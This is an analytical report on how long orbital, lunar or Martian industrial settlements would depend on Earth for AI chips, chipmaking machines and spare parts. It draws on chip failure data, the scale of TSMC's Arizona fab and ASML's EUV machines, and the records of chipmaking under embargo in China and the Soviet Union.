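# Industrial self-sufficiency beyond Earth and the end of Earth's leverage over AI compute

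## What Earth supplies, and what self-sufficiency would mean

Advanced AI systems run on specialised chips, and a handful of firms make nearly all of the best ones and the machines that produce them. Governments can therefore restrain an AI developer by forbidding those firms to sell to it. Several companies now plan to place large numbers of AI chips beyond Earth, first in orbit and later on the Moon. A settlement, here meaning any lasting industrial site in orbit, on the Moon or on Mars, whether crewed or run only by robots, would at first have to get its chips from Earth. For as long as it needed them, governments could influence the AI running there by cutting off supplies.

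SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has published a plan of this kind for the Moon. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the prospectus that the company filed before it sold shares to the public. Under the plan, lunar factories would turn local raw materials into AI satellites, with chips supplied from Earth. According to Fortune (2026), most of each satellite would be lunar material. None of this exists yet. NASA intends to build up power, cargo transport and communications on the Moon between 2029 and 2032, and to make its outpost livable for astronauts only after that. The AI hardware now bound for the Moon is modest. *SpaceX, NVIDIA push space AI from lunar exploration toward orbital data centers* (Lee, 2026) reports that Nvidia is bringing its Jetson processors, which are made for robots and other small machines, into lunar exploration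 missions.

### When deliveries stop

Suppose such a site exists and runs 100,000 AI chips from Earth, and Earth then stops sending more. The chips would keep computing at first, powered by local solar panels, but their number would fall because nobody could replace the ones that failed. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) models this problem for satellites that no technician can reach, and assumes that 9% of the working chips fail each year, which adds up to 38% over five years. At that rate the lunar site would have about 91,000 working chips after one year, 62,000 after five and 39,000 after ten.

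The 9% figure is based on only 54 days of data. Meta trained a model on 16,384 Nvidia chips over that period, and Tom's Hardware counts 148 interruptions from processor faults and 72 from memory faults. At that rate, the number of faults in a year would equal about 9% of the number of chips. Forethought reports 419 hardware failures, but that figure includes interruptions from every cause. Some faults clear after a restart, so the rate may overstate permanent losses. However, 54 days is too short to show how the failure rate changes as chips age.

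Older machines lasted longer. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke examines the failure records of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled racks, more than 95% of the processors survived three years, and roughly 60% to 90% survived six, depending on their position. Repairs helped, though. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that Titan's 18,688 processors went through three rounds of rework in nearly seven years, two of them on the mechanical assembly. Present-day AI clusters also rely on repair. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovery from hardware faults, cites IBM's experience that 2 to 5% of hardware fails each month and that many of the failures need the vendor to fix them. A lunar site under embargo would have no vendor, so it would permanently lose some hardware that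 an operator on Earth would have back within weeks.

The losses would affect training more than the use of finished models. Training a model occupies nearly all the chips at once in tight coordination, and Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won't Be In Space Anytime Soon* points out that one failure can then disrupt the whole system. Answering users' requests with a finished model, called inference, splits into independent jobs that the surviving chips can share. A cut-off site would probably keep running models for years after it had become a poor place to train them.

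### Why a few suppliers matter

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, and these make up most of the work of training or running an AI model. Compute means these chips and the machines built around them. A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon. The most demanding step in making them is lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on the wafer. Supply-chain controls are legal limits on the sale or export of AI chips, chip-making machines, or the parts and materials for either.

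Such a control works only if the buyer cannot buy elsewhere. The most advanced chips have few alternative suppliers. American firms design most of them, fabs in Taiwan make them, South Korean firms supply much of the memory, and a single Dutch company builds the lithography machines for the finest patterns. Leicht, in an essay on AI policy and orbital computing, traces the outsized importance of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to industrial decisions made decades ago. A government that wants to stop a shipment therefore needs the cooperation of only a few others.

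A settlement would also depend on rockets to deliver whatever Earth sells it. Forethought regards Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket, as the only vehicle that could carry computing hardware to orbit cheaply and often enough in the near term. SpaceX also wants to build an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon that would send finished satellites into space without rockets, but all the chips inside them would still have to be launched from Earth.

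### Chips, machines and spare parts

Earth's leverage here means its power to change what a settlement does by withholding goods the settlement cannot make. Remote off-switches, anti-satellite weapons and law are other kinds of power. How much leverage Earth keeps depends on which goods the settlement still has to import, and this section distinguishes three levels of dependence.

At the lowest level, the settlement has no self-sufficiency and imports finished chips, as in SpaceX's lunar plan. At this level, an embargo on chips starts the decline described above.

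A settlement that has its own fab, with machines from Earth, can replace dead chips and add new ones, so an embargo on chips alone does little to it. An embargo on machines keeps the fab's output from rising much and makes it hard to move to a newer process generation, which would allow smaller, more efficient transistors. If Earth's chips keep improving, the settlement's chips fall further behind every year.

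Even a settlement that could assemble those machines itself might depend on Earth to keep them running. Fabs consume very pure gases and chemicals and light-sensitive coatings, and their machines need new pumps, seals and optics. If Earth withholds these, the fab stops when its stores run out, and the settlement's chips then begin to fail without being replaced, as they would at a site with no fab. Earth's leverage over compute therefore ends only when the settlement can make the parts and materials too. A large enough store can outlast a particular dispute and make the threat weak in that dispute, but the settlement will still depend on Earth in the next one.

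Engineers who study space industry use "closure" to mean the share of its own equipment, by mass, that an industry can make from local materials. At full closure, it imports nothing. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) outlines a lunar industry that approaches full closure over several generations of equipment. The first machines arrive complete from Earth. Later generations import boxes of electronics, and then only bare chips. The industry next builds its own lithography machines, then its own chips, and eventually everything. Chips come late because the equipment for making them is heavy, intricate and expensive to launch, and would take up much of a young industry's effort. For the same reasons, the paper calls nearly full closure "vastly easier" than full closure.

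Closure is a poor guide to leverage, however, because it measures mass, and chips weigh very little. A settlement that made 99% of its new equipment by mass and imported only its chips would be almost self-sufficient by this measure, but its compute would depend on Earth as completely as if it imported everything. A lunar factory that built satellites mostly from local material and imported their chips would be in the same position.

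Metzger and colleagues do expect the last step to come, since an industry that keeps doubling would in a few decades need more chips than anyone could afford to launch. Their expectation depends on the assumption that, with some twenty more years of progress in robotics, robots on the Moon will be able to assemble a lithography machine at least as easily as factory workers on Earth do today. Their modelling does not test this assumption, and they call their assessment very rough.

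### Stock and flow

Supply-chain controls affect only chips that have not yet arrived. Leicht makes the same distinction for orbital data centres, which are solar-powered satellites that carry AI chips. Once the chips are in orbit, a government loses much of its ability to affect them, since it cannot send troops or cut a power line, but it keeps authority over firms and future launches. Leicht concludes that governments should insist on a remote shutdown system before the launches begin.

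The lunar site needs new chips both to replace those it loses and to grow, and growth takes far more. At a loss of 9% a year, the site's 100,000 chips require 9,000 replacements annually. Heffernan's *SpaceX* quotes the company's quarterly report, which puts the power draw of its AI chips on Earth, a common measure of a firm's compute, at 0.4 gigawatts in June 2025 and 1.4 gigawatts a year later. To grow at that pace, the lunar site would need 250,000 additional chips in its first year, nearly thirty times as many as it needs for replacement.

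A partial embargo therefore limits a settlement's growth first. The settlement might smuggle in, hoard or eventually make enough chips to keep its existing machines running, and still have no prospect of keeping up with Earth. Whether that counts as escaping Earth's leverage depends on what Earth wanted the leverage for.

### Frontier compute in two senses

Frontier compute can mean as much compute as the largest AI developers on Earth have at the time (the relative sense) or enough to train or run a model of a stated capability (the absolute sense).

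*SpaceX může na AI potřebovat bilion dolarů*, on the Czech news portal Centrum.cz, reports SpaceX's own figures of 1.7 gigawatts installed at the end of September 2026 and a target of about 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Suppose a settlement had the same 1.7 gigawatts in September 2026 and received nothing afterwards. If SpaceX hits its target, the settlement will have only 13% as much capacity as that one company fifteen months later, even if none of its chips fail. Musk's schedules tend to slip, but if SpaceX reached only half its target, the settlement would still have only about a quarter as much. The gap in computing power would be wider than the gap in gigawatts, since each generation of chips does more work per watt. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that in a data centre short of power, older chips can become uneconomical to run while they still work.

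Earth therefore still has leverage in the relative sense, since the settlement could no longer compete once deliveries stopped. In the absolute sense, Earth had lost its leverage before the embargo began. The settlement can still train or run any model that 1.7 gigawatts could train or run in September 2026, at least until a large share of its chips have failed. It also has every reason to keep old chips running after they would have been retired on Earth, because it cannot buy replacements. Its abilities might even improve for a while. New software can raise the performance of five-year-old Nvidia chips, according to an Alpine Macro analysts' note reported by Fortune (2025), and controls on goods cannot stop software from reaching the Moon by radio.

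A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival will care mostly about the relative sense. A government that fears a specific capability, such as a model that can help design a pathogen, has to care about the absolute sense, and an embargo that begins after delivery comes too late for that purpose.

### Orbit, the Moon and Mars

The effects of an embargo would depend on distance from Earth and on the materials available locally. The agency figures for Mars come from a NASA study, *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* (McBrayer, Chai and Judd). The figures for travel to the Moon come from a statement by Musk that Schneid (2026) reported. They are a company's claim about future flights; Apollo crews took about three days to reach the Moon.

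| | Low Earth orbit | Moon | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | Minutes to reach orbit | About 2 days (Musk) | 6 to 12 months, occasionally 4 |
| Launch opportunities | Daily | Every 10 days (Musk) | One window about every 26 months |
| Signal delay, one way | Milliseconds | Just over a second | About 3 to 22 minutes |
| Local raw materials | None | Regolith (loose dust and broken rock) rich in metals, silicon and oxygen; polar ice | Regolith, water ice, carbon dioxide from the air |

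Published signal delays between Earth and Mars vary, and some are wrong. NASA's public page *Space Communications* gives a one-way delay of 4 to 24 minutes, but light would cover the distances listed on the same page, 35 and 250 million miles, in about 3 and 22 minutes. Newsy's *Space Is So Big, Even Speed-Of-Light Messaging Can Seem Slow* gives 48 minutes for a reply from Mars, which is the 24-minute figure doubled. McBrayer and colleagues also find that the Sun interrupts contact for two to three weeks when it comes between the two planets.

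An orbital site has sunlight but no raw materials, so it could become independent of Earth only by drawing on the Moon or asteroids. Operators on Earth can steer robots on the Moon with a delay of seconds, and the early generations of equipment in Metzger and colleagues' scheme rely on this. The Moon was long thought to lack the hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen that industry needs, but Metzger and colleagues argue that its polar ice contains all three. The signal delay to Mars is too long for operators on Earth to steer robots through quick tasks, so a factory there would need a crew or robots that can work on their own.

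A supply cut would also take longest to affect a site on Mars. A site losing 9% of its chips a year would lose about 18% of them between launch windows, so it would have to keep large stores even on good terms with Earth. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, projects that large AI systems on Earth need 5 to 20% spare capacity to cope with failures, even with technicians nearby. Because ships arrive so rarely, a Martian settlement would need enough stores to give it considerable endurance, the time for which its compute stays useful after supplies stop. A lunar site with a delivery every ten days has less reason to keep large stores.

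### The question and the evidence

How long would settlements in orbit, on the Moon and on Mars depend on Earth for chips, chipmaking machines and spare parts? When could one of them build frontier compute, in either sense, that supply-chain controls no longer reach? Nobody has built a fab beyond Earth, so all the evidence is indirect.

Today's chip industry gives an idea of how much a settlement would have to reproduce, although a settlement might accept much simpler chips. China and the Soviet Union both made chips under embargo, but they had large populations and whole industrial economies, so their experience probably makes self-sufficiency look easier than it would be for a small site on another world. Researchers have grown semiconductor crystals in orbit and have made metals, glass and parts from real or imitation regolith. Those experiments can show whether a single step works on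 a small scale, but they provide little evidence about whether a thousand steps would work in sequence. Models of self-expanding industry do combine the steps, but their growth rates are assumptions. Computers already in orbit provide some data on how chips age there, mostly from a few machines over a few years. Law determines what governments may forbid a company to send. Only companies' own plans and outsiders' forecasts give dates, and the people making them often have a commercial interest.

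## How AI chips are made on Earth

To make its own AI processors, a settlement would have to reproduce a process that takes several months to turn quartz into a finished chip. A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand operations, in machines from dozens of firms. A few of those operations would be easier on the Moon than in Taiwan, but many would be harder.

### From quartz to wafer

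Quartz is silicon dioxide. Smelters heat it with carbon in an electric furnace, where the carbon removes the oxygen and leaves silicon that is about 99% pure. Chips need silicon with no more than roughly one foreign atom per billion. Their transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, depend on particular impurities that chipmakers add in exact amounts, and stray impurities would disrupt them. Refiners react the silicon with hydrogen chloride to form a liquid, distil it repeatedly, and pass its vapour, mixed with hydrogen, over hot silicon rods, where very pure silicon builds up. A few firms in Germany, the United States and Japan make most chip-grade silicon.

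Crystal growers melt this silicon at about 1,400 °C in a crucible of fused quartz. They touch a seed crystal to the surface and pull it slowly upwards, so that the melt freezes onto it as a single crystal. The crucible gradually dissolves, so the growers have to keep replacing it. Most of the purest quartz for crucibles comes from one mining district, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Saws then cut the crystal into wafers 300 mm across, and polishing machines make them almost perfectly flat. Two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, supply around half of the world's wafers.

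Low gravity might improve the crystals. *Six Hypotheses for Accelerating the Lunar Economy* (2024) proposes growing silicon wafers on the Moon because crystals grown in microgravity have been up to 60% larger and up to 80% more uniform than crystals from Earth. But the Moon has a sixth of Earth's gravity, which is enough to stir molten silicon. Silicon from Earth is also already good enough for the most advanced chips on sale, so a settlement with better crystals would still need all the later steps.

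A settlement could put off this stage for years by stockpiling blank wafers, which keep well in clean storage. A blank wafer weighs about 130 grams, so a year's supply for a fab that processes 30,000 a month comes to about 46 tonnes. Of everything a fab uses up, silicon may be the easiest to stockpile, even though the Moon and Mars have plenty of it in the ground.

### Building the circuit in layers

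A processor has billions of transistors in the surface of the silicon and a dozen or more levels of metal wiring above them. Chipmakers build these one layer at a time. For a typical layer, one machine coats the wafer with a thin film and another spreads a light-sensitive liquid, the photoresist, over the film. The lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the resist from a mask, a plate that carries that layer's design. A developer liquid washes away the parts of the resist that the light has altered, and plasma, an electrically charged gas, etches away the film wherever the resist is gone. In a step called doping, another machine shoots atoms of boron, phosphorus or arsenic into the layers that form the transistors to control how the silicon conducts.

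*Space Solar Power Review Vol 5 Num 2 1985* outlined a chip factory in space that would repeat the cycle from deposition to lithography more than ten times, which was typical for chips at the time. AI processors now need several dozen cycles. EUV machines print only the most intricate layers, and according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, various DUV machines print the rest. ASML, a Dutch firm, makes both kinds and is the only maker of EUV machines.

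| Step | What it uses up | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition (adding films) | Silane, metal compounds, nitrogen | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan), ASM International (Netherlands) |
| Lithography | Photoresist, developer, masks | ASML; Canon and Nikon (Japan) for DUV only |
| Etching | Fluorine and chlorine gases | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
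| Doping | Compounds of boron, phosphorus and arsenic | Applied Materials, Axcelis (US) |
| Cleaning and polishing | Very pure water, acids, abrasive slurry | Screen and Ebara (Japan), Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| Inspection and testing | Probe cards | KLA and Teradyne (US), Advantest (Japan) |
| Packaging | Substrates, solder, resin, memory stacks | TSMC for the packaging of most AI processors; SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea) and Micron (US) for the memory |

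Most of the gases have to be at least 99.999% pure, and some far purer. The photoresists come mainly from Japan and typically last about a year or less, even in cold storage. An embargoed fab would therefore run out of usable photoresist long before silicon, no matter how much of each it had bought. It would also need a way to make masks, since every new chip design requires a new set of several dozen. The 1985 factory could have avoided masks by drawing patterns directly onto the wafer with an electron beam. Laboratories use this method, but it still needs resist and is far too slow to make large processors by the million.

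When the last layer is complete, testers touch probes to every chip on the wafer to find the ones that work. The working chips still need high-bandwidth memory, because an AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data. This memory consists of chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor, and only the three memory firms in the table make it in quantity. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory on a shared base with very fine wiring.

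Even the United States depends on other countries for part of this process. *TSMC Arizona*, an encyclopedia article, lists two advanced packaging plants at TSMC's Arizona site as announced, with no start date. Digital Citizen's *TSMC Says US Chip Fabs Cost Up to Five Times More* notes that the supply chain stays divided as long as Arizona's wafers have to travel elsewhere for packaging.

### The scale of a leading fab

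TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, built Fab 21 in Arizona, far from its home suppliers, so the project is a useful measure of what a settlement would be taking on. Construction began in 2021. *TSMC Arizona* dates the start of production to early 2025, at 10,000 wafers a month with a plan for 30,000. It gives an estimated construction cost of $40 billion, which TSMC announced in 2022 for its first two fabs there combined. The first fab therefore took about four years, in a rich country that supplied roads, power, builders and as much money as the project needed.

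The fab stands on a site of more than 1,100 acres (about 4.5 square kilometres), according to TSMC. About 3,000 engineers, technicians and support staff work there, and about 700 sealed pods carry wafers between machines on overhead tracks, according to Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026). TSMC Arizona expects to need 6,000 staff for three fabs by the end of the decade (*High-Volume Chip Producer TSMC Arizona*, In Business Magazine). A fab of this class draws over 100 megawatts of electricity and takes in millions of litres of water a day, mainly for cleaning. Fortune (2024) reports that TSMC's water use per unit has risen as chips have become more complex.

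These 3,000 people run the machines but do not make them, or the gases, resists and wafers. They also rely on experience that is hard to move. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs* reports that close to 90% of TSMC's more than 83,000 employees are Taiwanese, and the company has had trouble getting visas for foreign staff in Arizona. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC allocates $20 billion to Arizona expansion* lists that problem alongside shortages of labour and water and worries about future electricity. The fab still made a profit of $514 million in its first full year, as money and an established parent company could overcome its difficulties.

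*Heterogenous v. homogenous manufacturing*, an essay on why a Mars colony could not become independent, argues that a colony could not build a much smaller fab with present technology. Factories pay for themselves only by making one kind of thing for a world market, while a colony would need small numbers of perhaps a hundred thousand kinds of part. Nobody knows how to build a compact, low-output fab for the newest chips.

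The essay is right that no such fab exists, but most of its argument is about cost. Research laboratories make small numbers of advanced chips at enormous expense per chip, and a settlement under embargo would have no cheaper source. The bigger obstacle is that a production line needs at least one of nearly every kind of machine, whether it processes a hundred wafers a month or ten thousand. Lower output reduces the number of duplicate machines but barely changes the variety of machines and spare parts needed.

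### The EUV machine

Lithography uses the greatest variety of parts. ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years on developing EUV machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the most capable DUV machines. EUV light is hard to produce. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes how a laser fires at droplets of molten tin 60,000 times a second, turning each into a ball of plasma that emits a flash of EUV light.

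Air and glass absorb that light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors, each made of more than a hundred precisely deposited layers. The light reflects about eleven times on its way to the wafer, and each mirror reflects at most 70% of what reaches it (Frontier | Winston, *ASML*, 2026). At most about 2% of the light is left at the end, which is one reason the machine needs such a powerful laser and draws more than a megawatt. The wafers also have to move fast, so the tables that carry them float on magnets and accelerate at up to seven times Earth's gravity (ASML, *Mechanics and mechatronics*).

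ASML's newest EUV machine, the High-NA, weighs 150 tonnes. The first one came in 250 crates and took 250 engineers six months to install, an ASML spokesperson told the Taipei Times (2024). A standard EUV machine costs about $183 million (Tom's Hardware, *ASML's High-NA chipmaking tool will cost $380 million*) and travels to the customer on three Boeing 747 cargo planes (Raaijmakers, *Doing nothing is not an option*).

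The number of parts in an EUV machine depends on what counts as one part. Penn's *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country* gives about 100,000 for the whole machine, while *EUV complexity*, a caption on the trade site Optics.org, gives more than 457,000 for what appears to be the laser alone. The German firm Trumpf supplies the laser, which weighs 17 tonnes.

ASML buys most of these parts. The *Strategic report* in ASML's annual report for 2025 counts 5,100 suppliers and says that many components come from a single supplier, especially in EUV machines, where a second would often make no economic sense. The most critical supplier is Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany, which makes all the lenses and mirrors. ASML writes that it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business" if Zeiss stopped supplying them for long. A settlement that wanted to build EUV machines would therefore have to learn to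 do the work of Zeiss, Trumpf and thousands of smaller firms as well as ASML's own.

Buying a machine and keeping it running is a far smaller task, but it also ties the fab to Earth. About 10,000 ASML employees work in customer support, and the company meets more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours, according to ASML's *Customer support*. It does this by keeping parts in more than 50 warehouses close to its customers, according to Randstad's *Warehouse manager*, a job advertisement. BitcoinMiningStock's *ASML Holding N.V. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call* puts ASML's 2025 revenue from servicing and upgrading machines already in use at €8.2 billion, a quarter of its total sales. That includes optional upgrades, so it overstates the cost of keeping the machines running. A fab on Mars would have to rely on its own stock of parts between launch windows, so its operators would have to guess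 years ahead which parts would fail.

Chipmaking machines can last for decades. ASML reports that about 95% of the systems it sold in the past 30 years are still in use, including nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, a design from the early 1990s. It intends to keep those running until at least 2035. To do so, it has had to redesign electronics that suppliers no longer make, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer some components, because the engineers who knew them were retiring. A settlement could probably do some of this work itself, and 3D printing would help with the mechanical parts. But the replacement electronics are chips too, often of kinds that a fab devoted to AI processors does not make.

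### Vacuum, gravity, dust and water

Many chip-making machines need a vacuum, which an airless site has outside its walls. On Earth, pumps run continuously to keep the deposition, etching, doping and EUV chambers at low pressure. A lunar fab could replace some of those pumps with a valve to the outside. It could not leave the chambers open, because deposition and etching need gases at a controlled pressure, and an EUV machine keeps a little hydrogen around its mirrors to protect them from tin. Any gas that escaped through the valve would be lost. The Moon has little easily accessible chlorine or fluorine, so the fab would have to capture and reuse them, which would require pumps.

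Other steps need liquids, and most liquids boil away in a vacuum. Around 2000, researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada tried to design chipmaking processes that avoid them. In *Process Development for Fabrication of Silicon Semiconductor Devices in a Low Gravity*, Pfeiffer (2000), supervised by Glenn Chapman, worked on making silicon devices in high vacuum. Chapman's list, *Microfabrication in Space Papers*, includes an analysis suggesting that making chips in orbit might be profitable even at the launch prices of the time.

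Factories in Space's *Orbital Microfabrication* (2018) summarises research on making chips in orbit. Replacing wet processes with dry ones would save equipment, mass and supplies. In the basic model, an orbital fab making 5,000 wafers a month would cost 103% more to run than existing fabs on Earth. With better processes and cheaper launches, it would cost 58% as much to run as an advanced future fab on Earth. These figures come from a cost model for the much simpler chips of that period, and the 58% figure depends on guesses about two future prices.

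Tests in space have barely started. The American startup Besxar plans to fly pods the size of microwave ovens on SpaceX boosters to expose them to near-vacuum for a few minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceX to launch reusable Fabships for orbital chip manufacturing experiments*. Kratos' *A new commercial ecosystem for space-based semiconductor manufacturing* describes the industry as working on crystals for now, and possibly on complete chips later.

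Gravity affects both the liquids and the optics used in chipmaking. In orbit a liquid does not drain or settle, so even rinsing a wafer would need a new method. On the Moon and Mars, liquids run downhill, so ordinary cleaning and coating machines could probably work after some redesign. A large mirror sags slightly under its own weight, and mirrors for EUV light have to keep their shape to a fraction of a nanometre. A machine that Zeiss and ASML adjusted on Earth would probably be out of adjustment on the Moon and need correcting there.

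Wherever chips are made, a speck of dust larger than a transistor can ruin one. Lunar dust is sharp, clings to surfaces and gets into seals, but with no air to hold it up, it falls back to the ground when disturbed. On Mars, the thin air keeps fine dust aloft for long periods. A fab in either place would be protected by airlocks and filters, as fabs on Earth are, so dust would cause more trouble outside, where it would wear down mining equipment, vehicles and solar panels.

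Water would limit a fab on the Moon more than one on Mars, where ice is more widespread. Ice from the lunar poles could supply a fab, but the fab would have to recycle much more of its water than fabs on Earth, which can replace their losses from the city supply. TSMC is planning a plant in Arizona to reclaim its industrial water, so the technology exists.

Radiation would probably harm chip manufacturing less than chip operation. The dose a photoresist needs to form a pattern is many thousands of times larger than cosmic rays would deliver in a year, so the resist would not fog. The electronics that control the machines would suffer faults and need shielding, which regolith can provide.

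### Would older chips be enough?

A settlement could avoid EUV by making older kinds of chip. TSMC used only DUV machines to make its first 7 nm chips and every earlier generation. ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines, but it names Canon and Nikon as its main competitors in DUV. According to Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, a Chinese state-owned firm reportedly plans to make five of the more advanced DUV machines in 2026, compared with the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025. Many older machines are also resold. A settlement could therefore choose among more sellers, though export controls already cover the best DUV machines and governments could also forbid companies from servicing them.

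A settlement that uses older chips needs many more of them, and much more power, for the same amount of computing. Nvidia's B200, a 4 nm generation processor introduced in 2024, draws up to 1,000 watts, so a gigawatt runs a million of them, leaving aside the servers, network and cooling that any of these chips would need. The table uses Nvidia's published peak speeds and power ratings.

| Chip and year | Process generation | Trillion calculations per second | Power per chip | Chips needed to match a million B200s | Power for those chips |
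|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, 2024 | 4 nm | 2,250 | 1,000 W | 1 million | 1 GW |
| A100, 2020 | 7 nm | 312 | 400 W | 7.2 million | 2.9 GW |
| V100, 2017 | 12 nm | 125 | 300 W | 18 million | 5.4 GW |
| M40, 2015 | 28 nm | 7 | 250 W | 321 million | 80 GW |

The M40's speed is given for 32-bit numbers and the others' for 16-bit numbers, which are quicker to calculate with and usually precise enough for AI. This makes the M40 look weaker than it is, but it also shows how much of the progress since 2015 came from better design. A settlement with a 28 nm fab could use newer designs than those of 2015. Even in 2015, Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, also a 28 nm chip, performed 92 trillion 8-bit calculations per second at a rated 75 watts. The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit calculations per second. By this measure, 49 million of Google's chips, drawing 3.7 gigawatts, would match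 the million B200s.

Solar power could cover a difference of that size. In orbit near Earth, a square metre facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts. Solar cells that convert 30% of that sunlight would need 2.5 square kilometres to supply one gigawatt, and 13 square kilometres to supply the 5.4 gigawatts for the V100s. Radiators to shed the V100s' heat would add about 4 square kilometres if they ran at 60 °C and radiated from both sides. A lunar industry might make panels and radiators from local material fairly early, since they are large and simple. At most places on the Moon, though, the night lasts two weeks, and Mars gets less than half as much sunlight as Earth's orbit. Supplying 80 gigawatts for the M40s would take 200 square kilometres of panels even in constant sun.

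The number of wafers is a harder limit than power. A 300 mm wafer fits about 60 chips of the V100's size, and the B200 consists of two chips nearly as large. If every chip on each wafer worked, a million B200s would take about 33,000 wafers, or a little over three months of output at the initial rate of TSMC's Arizona fab. The 18 million V100s would take 300,000 wafers, or two and a half years of output. Replacing the 9% of V100s that might fail each year would take another 2,250 wafers a month, nearly a quarter of the fab's initial output.

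These are minimum figures, because a real fab has to discard some of its chips. They describe a settlement that reaches one gigawatt some years after it has a working fab the size of the one in Arizona. That might be enough for frontier compute in the absolute sense, since a gigawatt of B200s can train very capable models, but it is far too little in the relative sense. Matching SpaceX's target of 13 gigawatts, even if all of it were B200s, would take 234 million V100s drawing 70 gigawatts.

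Whether memory becomes the limit depends on which memory the settlement can get. Eighteen V100s together can read from their memory about twice as fast as one B200, but they use high-bandwidth memory, which comes from the same few firms as today's. Google's 28 nm chip used ordinary memory and could read only 34 gigabytes a second, against 8,000 for the B200. Matching the B200s' memory speed would take 235 million of Google's chips instead of 49 million, drawing nearly 18 gigawatts. Google's engineers calculated in 2017 that the faster memory then common on graphics cards would have roughly tripled the chip's real performance. A settlement that could make 28 nm processors but not fast memory would have many idle processors.

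The links between chips pose a similar problem, more because of their number than their speed. A V100 can exchange data with its neighbours at 300 gigabytes a second and a B200 at 1,800, so the V100 has more bandwidth for each calculation. However, a large model that fits into the memory of six B200s takes up 32 V100s, so data that would stay inside one B200 has to move between V100s. The V100s would have about 108 million chip-to-chip links, against 18 million for the B200s. Beyond small groups, the traffic also passes through switches, which are chips that the settlement would have to make too.

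If 9% of chips failed each year, 18 million V100s would lose one about every 20 seconds, while a million B200s would lose one about every six minutes. A training run that used all the V100s at once would need software that could handle failures almost continuously. Failures would disrupt inference much less.

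## Making chips under embargo: China and the Soviet Union

A settlement with its own fab would have to keep making chips after the best suppliers stopped selling to it, as the Soviet Union and China have had to do. Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet Union from 1950, and the United States and its allies have tightened controls on China since 2018. The records of both countries show when a supply stopped and when, if ever, a domestic replacement appeared. Neither country lost all its foreign supplies, so a settlement that did would probably have a harder time.

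### What China replaced, and how fast

Jacobs reports in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that the US government began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of ASML's EUV machines to China, and that in 2022 it introduced broad controls on chip-making tools, including some DUV machines. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, lost TSMC as its manufacturer in late 2020. The US added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

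| Supply that stopped | When | Chinese replacement | Time since the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's processors for Huawei phones | Late 2020 | 7 nm processor from SMIC, on sale in August 2023 | About 3 years |
| The best immersion DUV machines | 2022 and after | About five machines in 2026, which still need testing | About 4 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | Enough for about 240,000 AI chips in 2026 | Under 2 years, in small amounts |
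| EUV machines | From 2018 | Prototype in early 2025 that produces EUV light; working chips by 2028 (official) or 2030 (insiders) | About 7 years to the prototype, 10 to 12 to chips |

The last column understates the effort because some of the work began before the controls. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), whose engineers helped build the new DUV machines, has worked on lithography since 2002.

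### 7 nm chips without EUV

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, replaced TSMC fairly quickly because it already had fabs full of foreign machines. Tom's Hardware attributes SMIC's progress to equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools.

A DUV machine cannot print lines as close together as a 7 nm chip needs, so SMIC uses multi-patterning. The machine prints widely spaced lines, and other machines coat the sides of each line with a thin film. Etching then removes the original line and leaves the film on its two sides standing, which halves the spacing. A second round halves it again. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and inferred that SMIC starts with a pattern that repeats every 128 nm and ends with one that repeats every 32 nm.

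SMIC now packs transistors about as densely as TSMC does in N6, a 7 nm-class process that dates from 2020 and uses EUV for some layers. To do this, SMIC uses extra deposition and etching steps, each of which can spoil a wafer. Its chips also use more power. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, Apple's low-power processor core does 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, though part of that gap comes from Apple's better design. Some of the Huawei phones they opened also contained recent memory chips from Samsung, a Korean company, even though the phones are a showpiece of Chinese self-sufficiency.

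Huawei has since found another way to add transistors, by stacking them in layers. *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the company's claim of a 53.5% gain in density.

### AI chips: yield and memory

AI processors are harder to make than phone processors because they are larger. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a large chip is more likely to contain one. The Kirin 9030, a phone processor, measures about 140 square millimetres. If half of all chips that size worked, then with the same density of defects about 14% would work at 400 square millimetres and 4% at 665.

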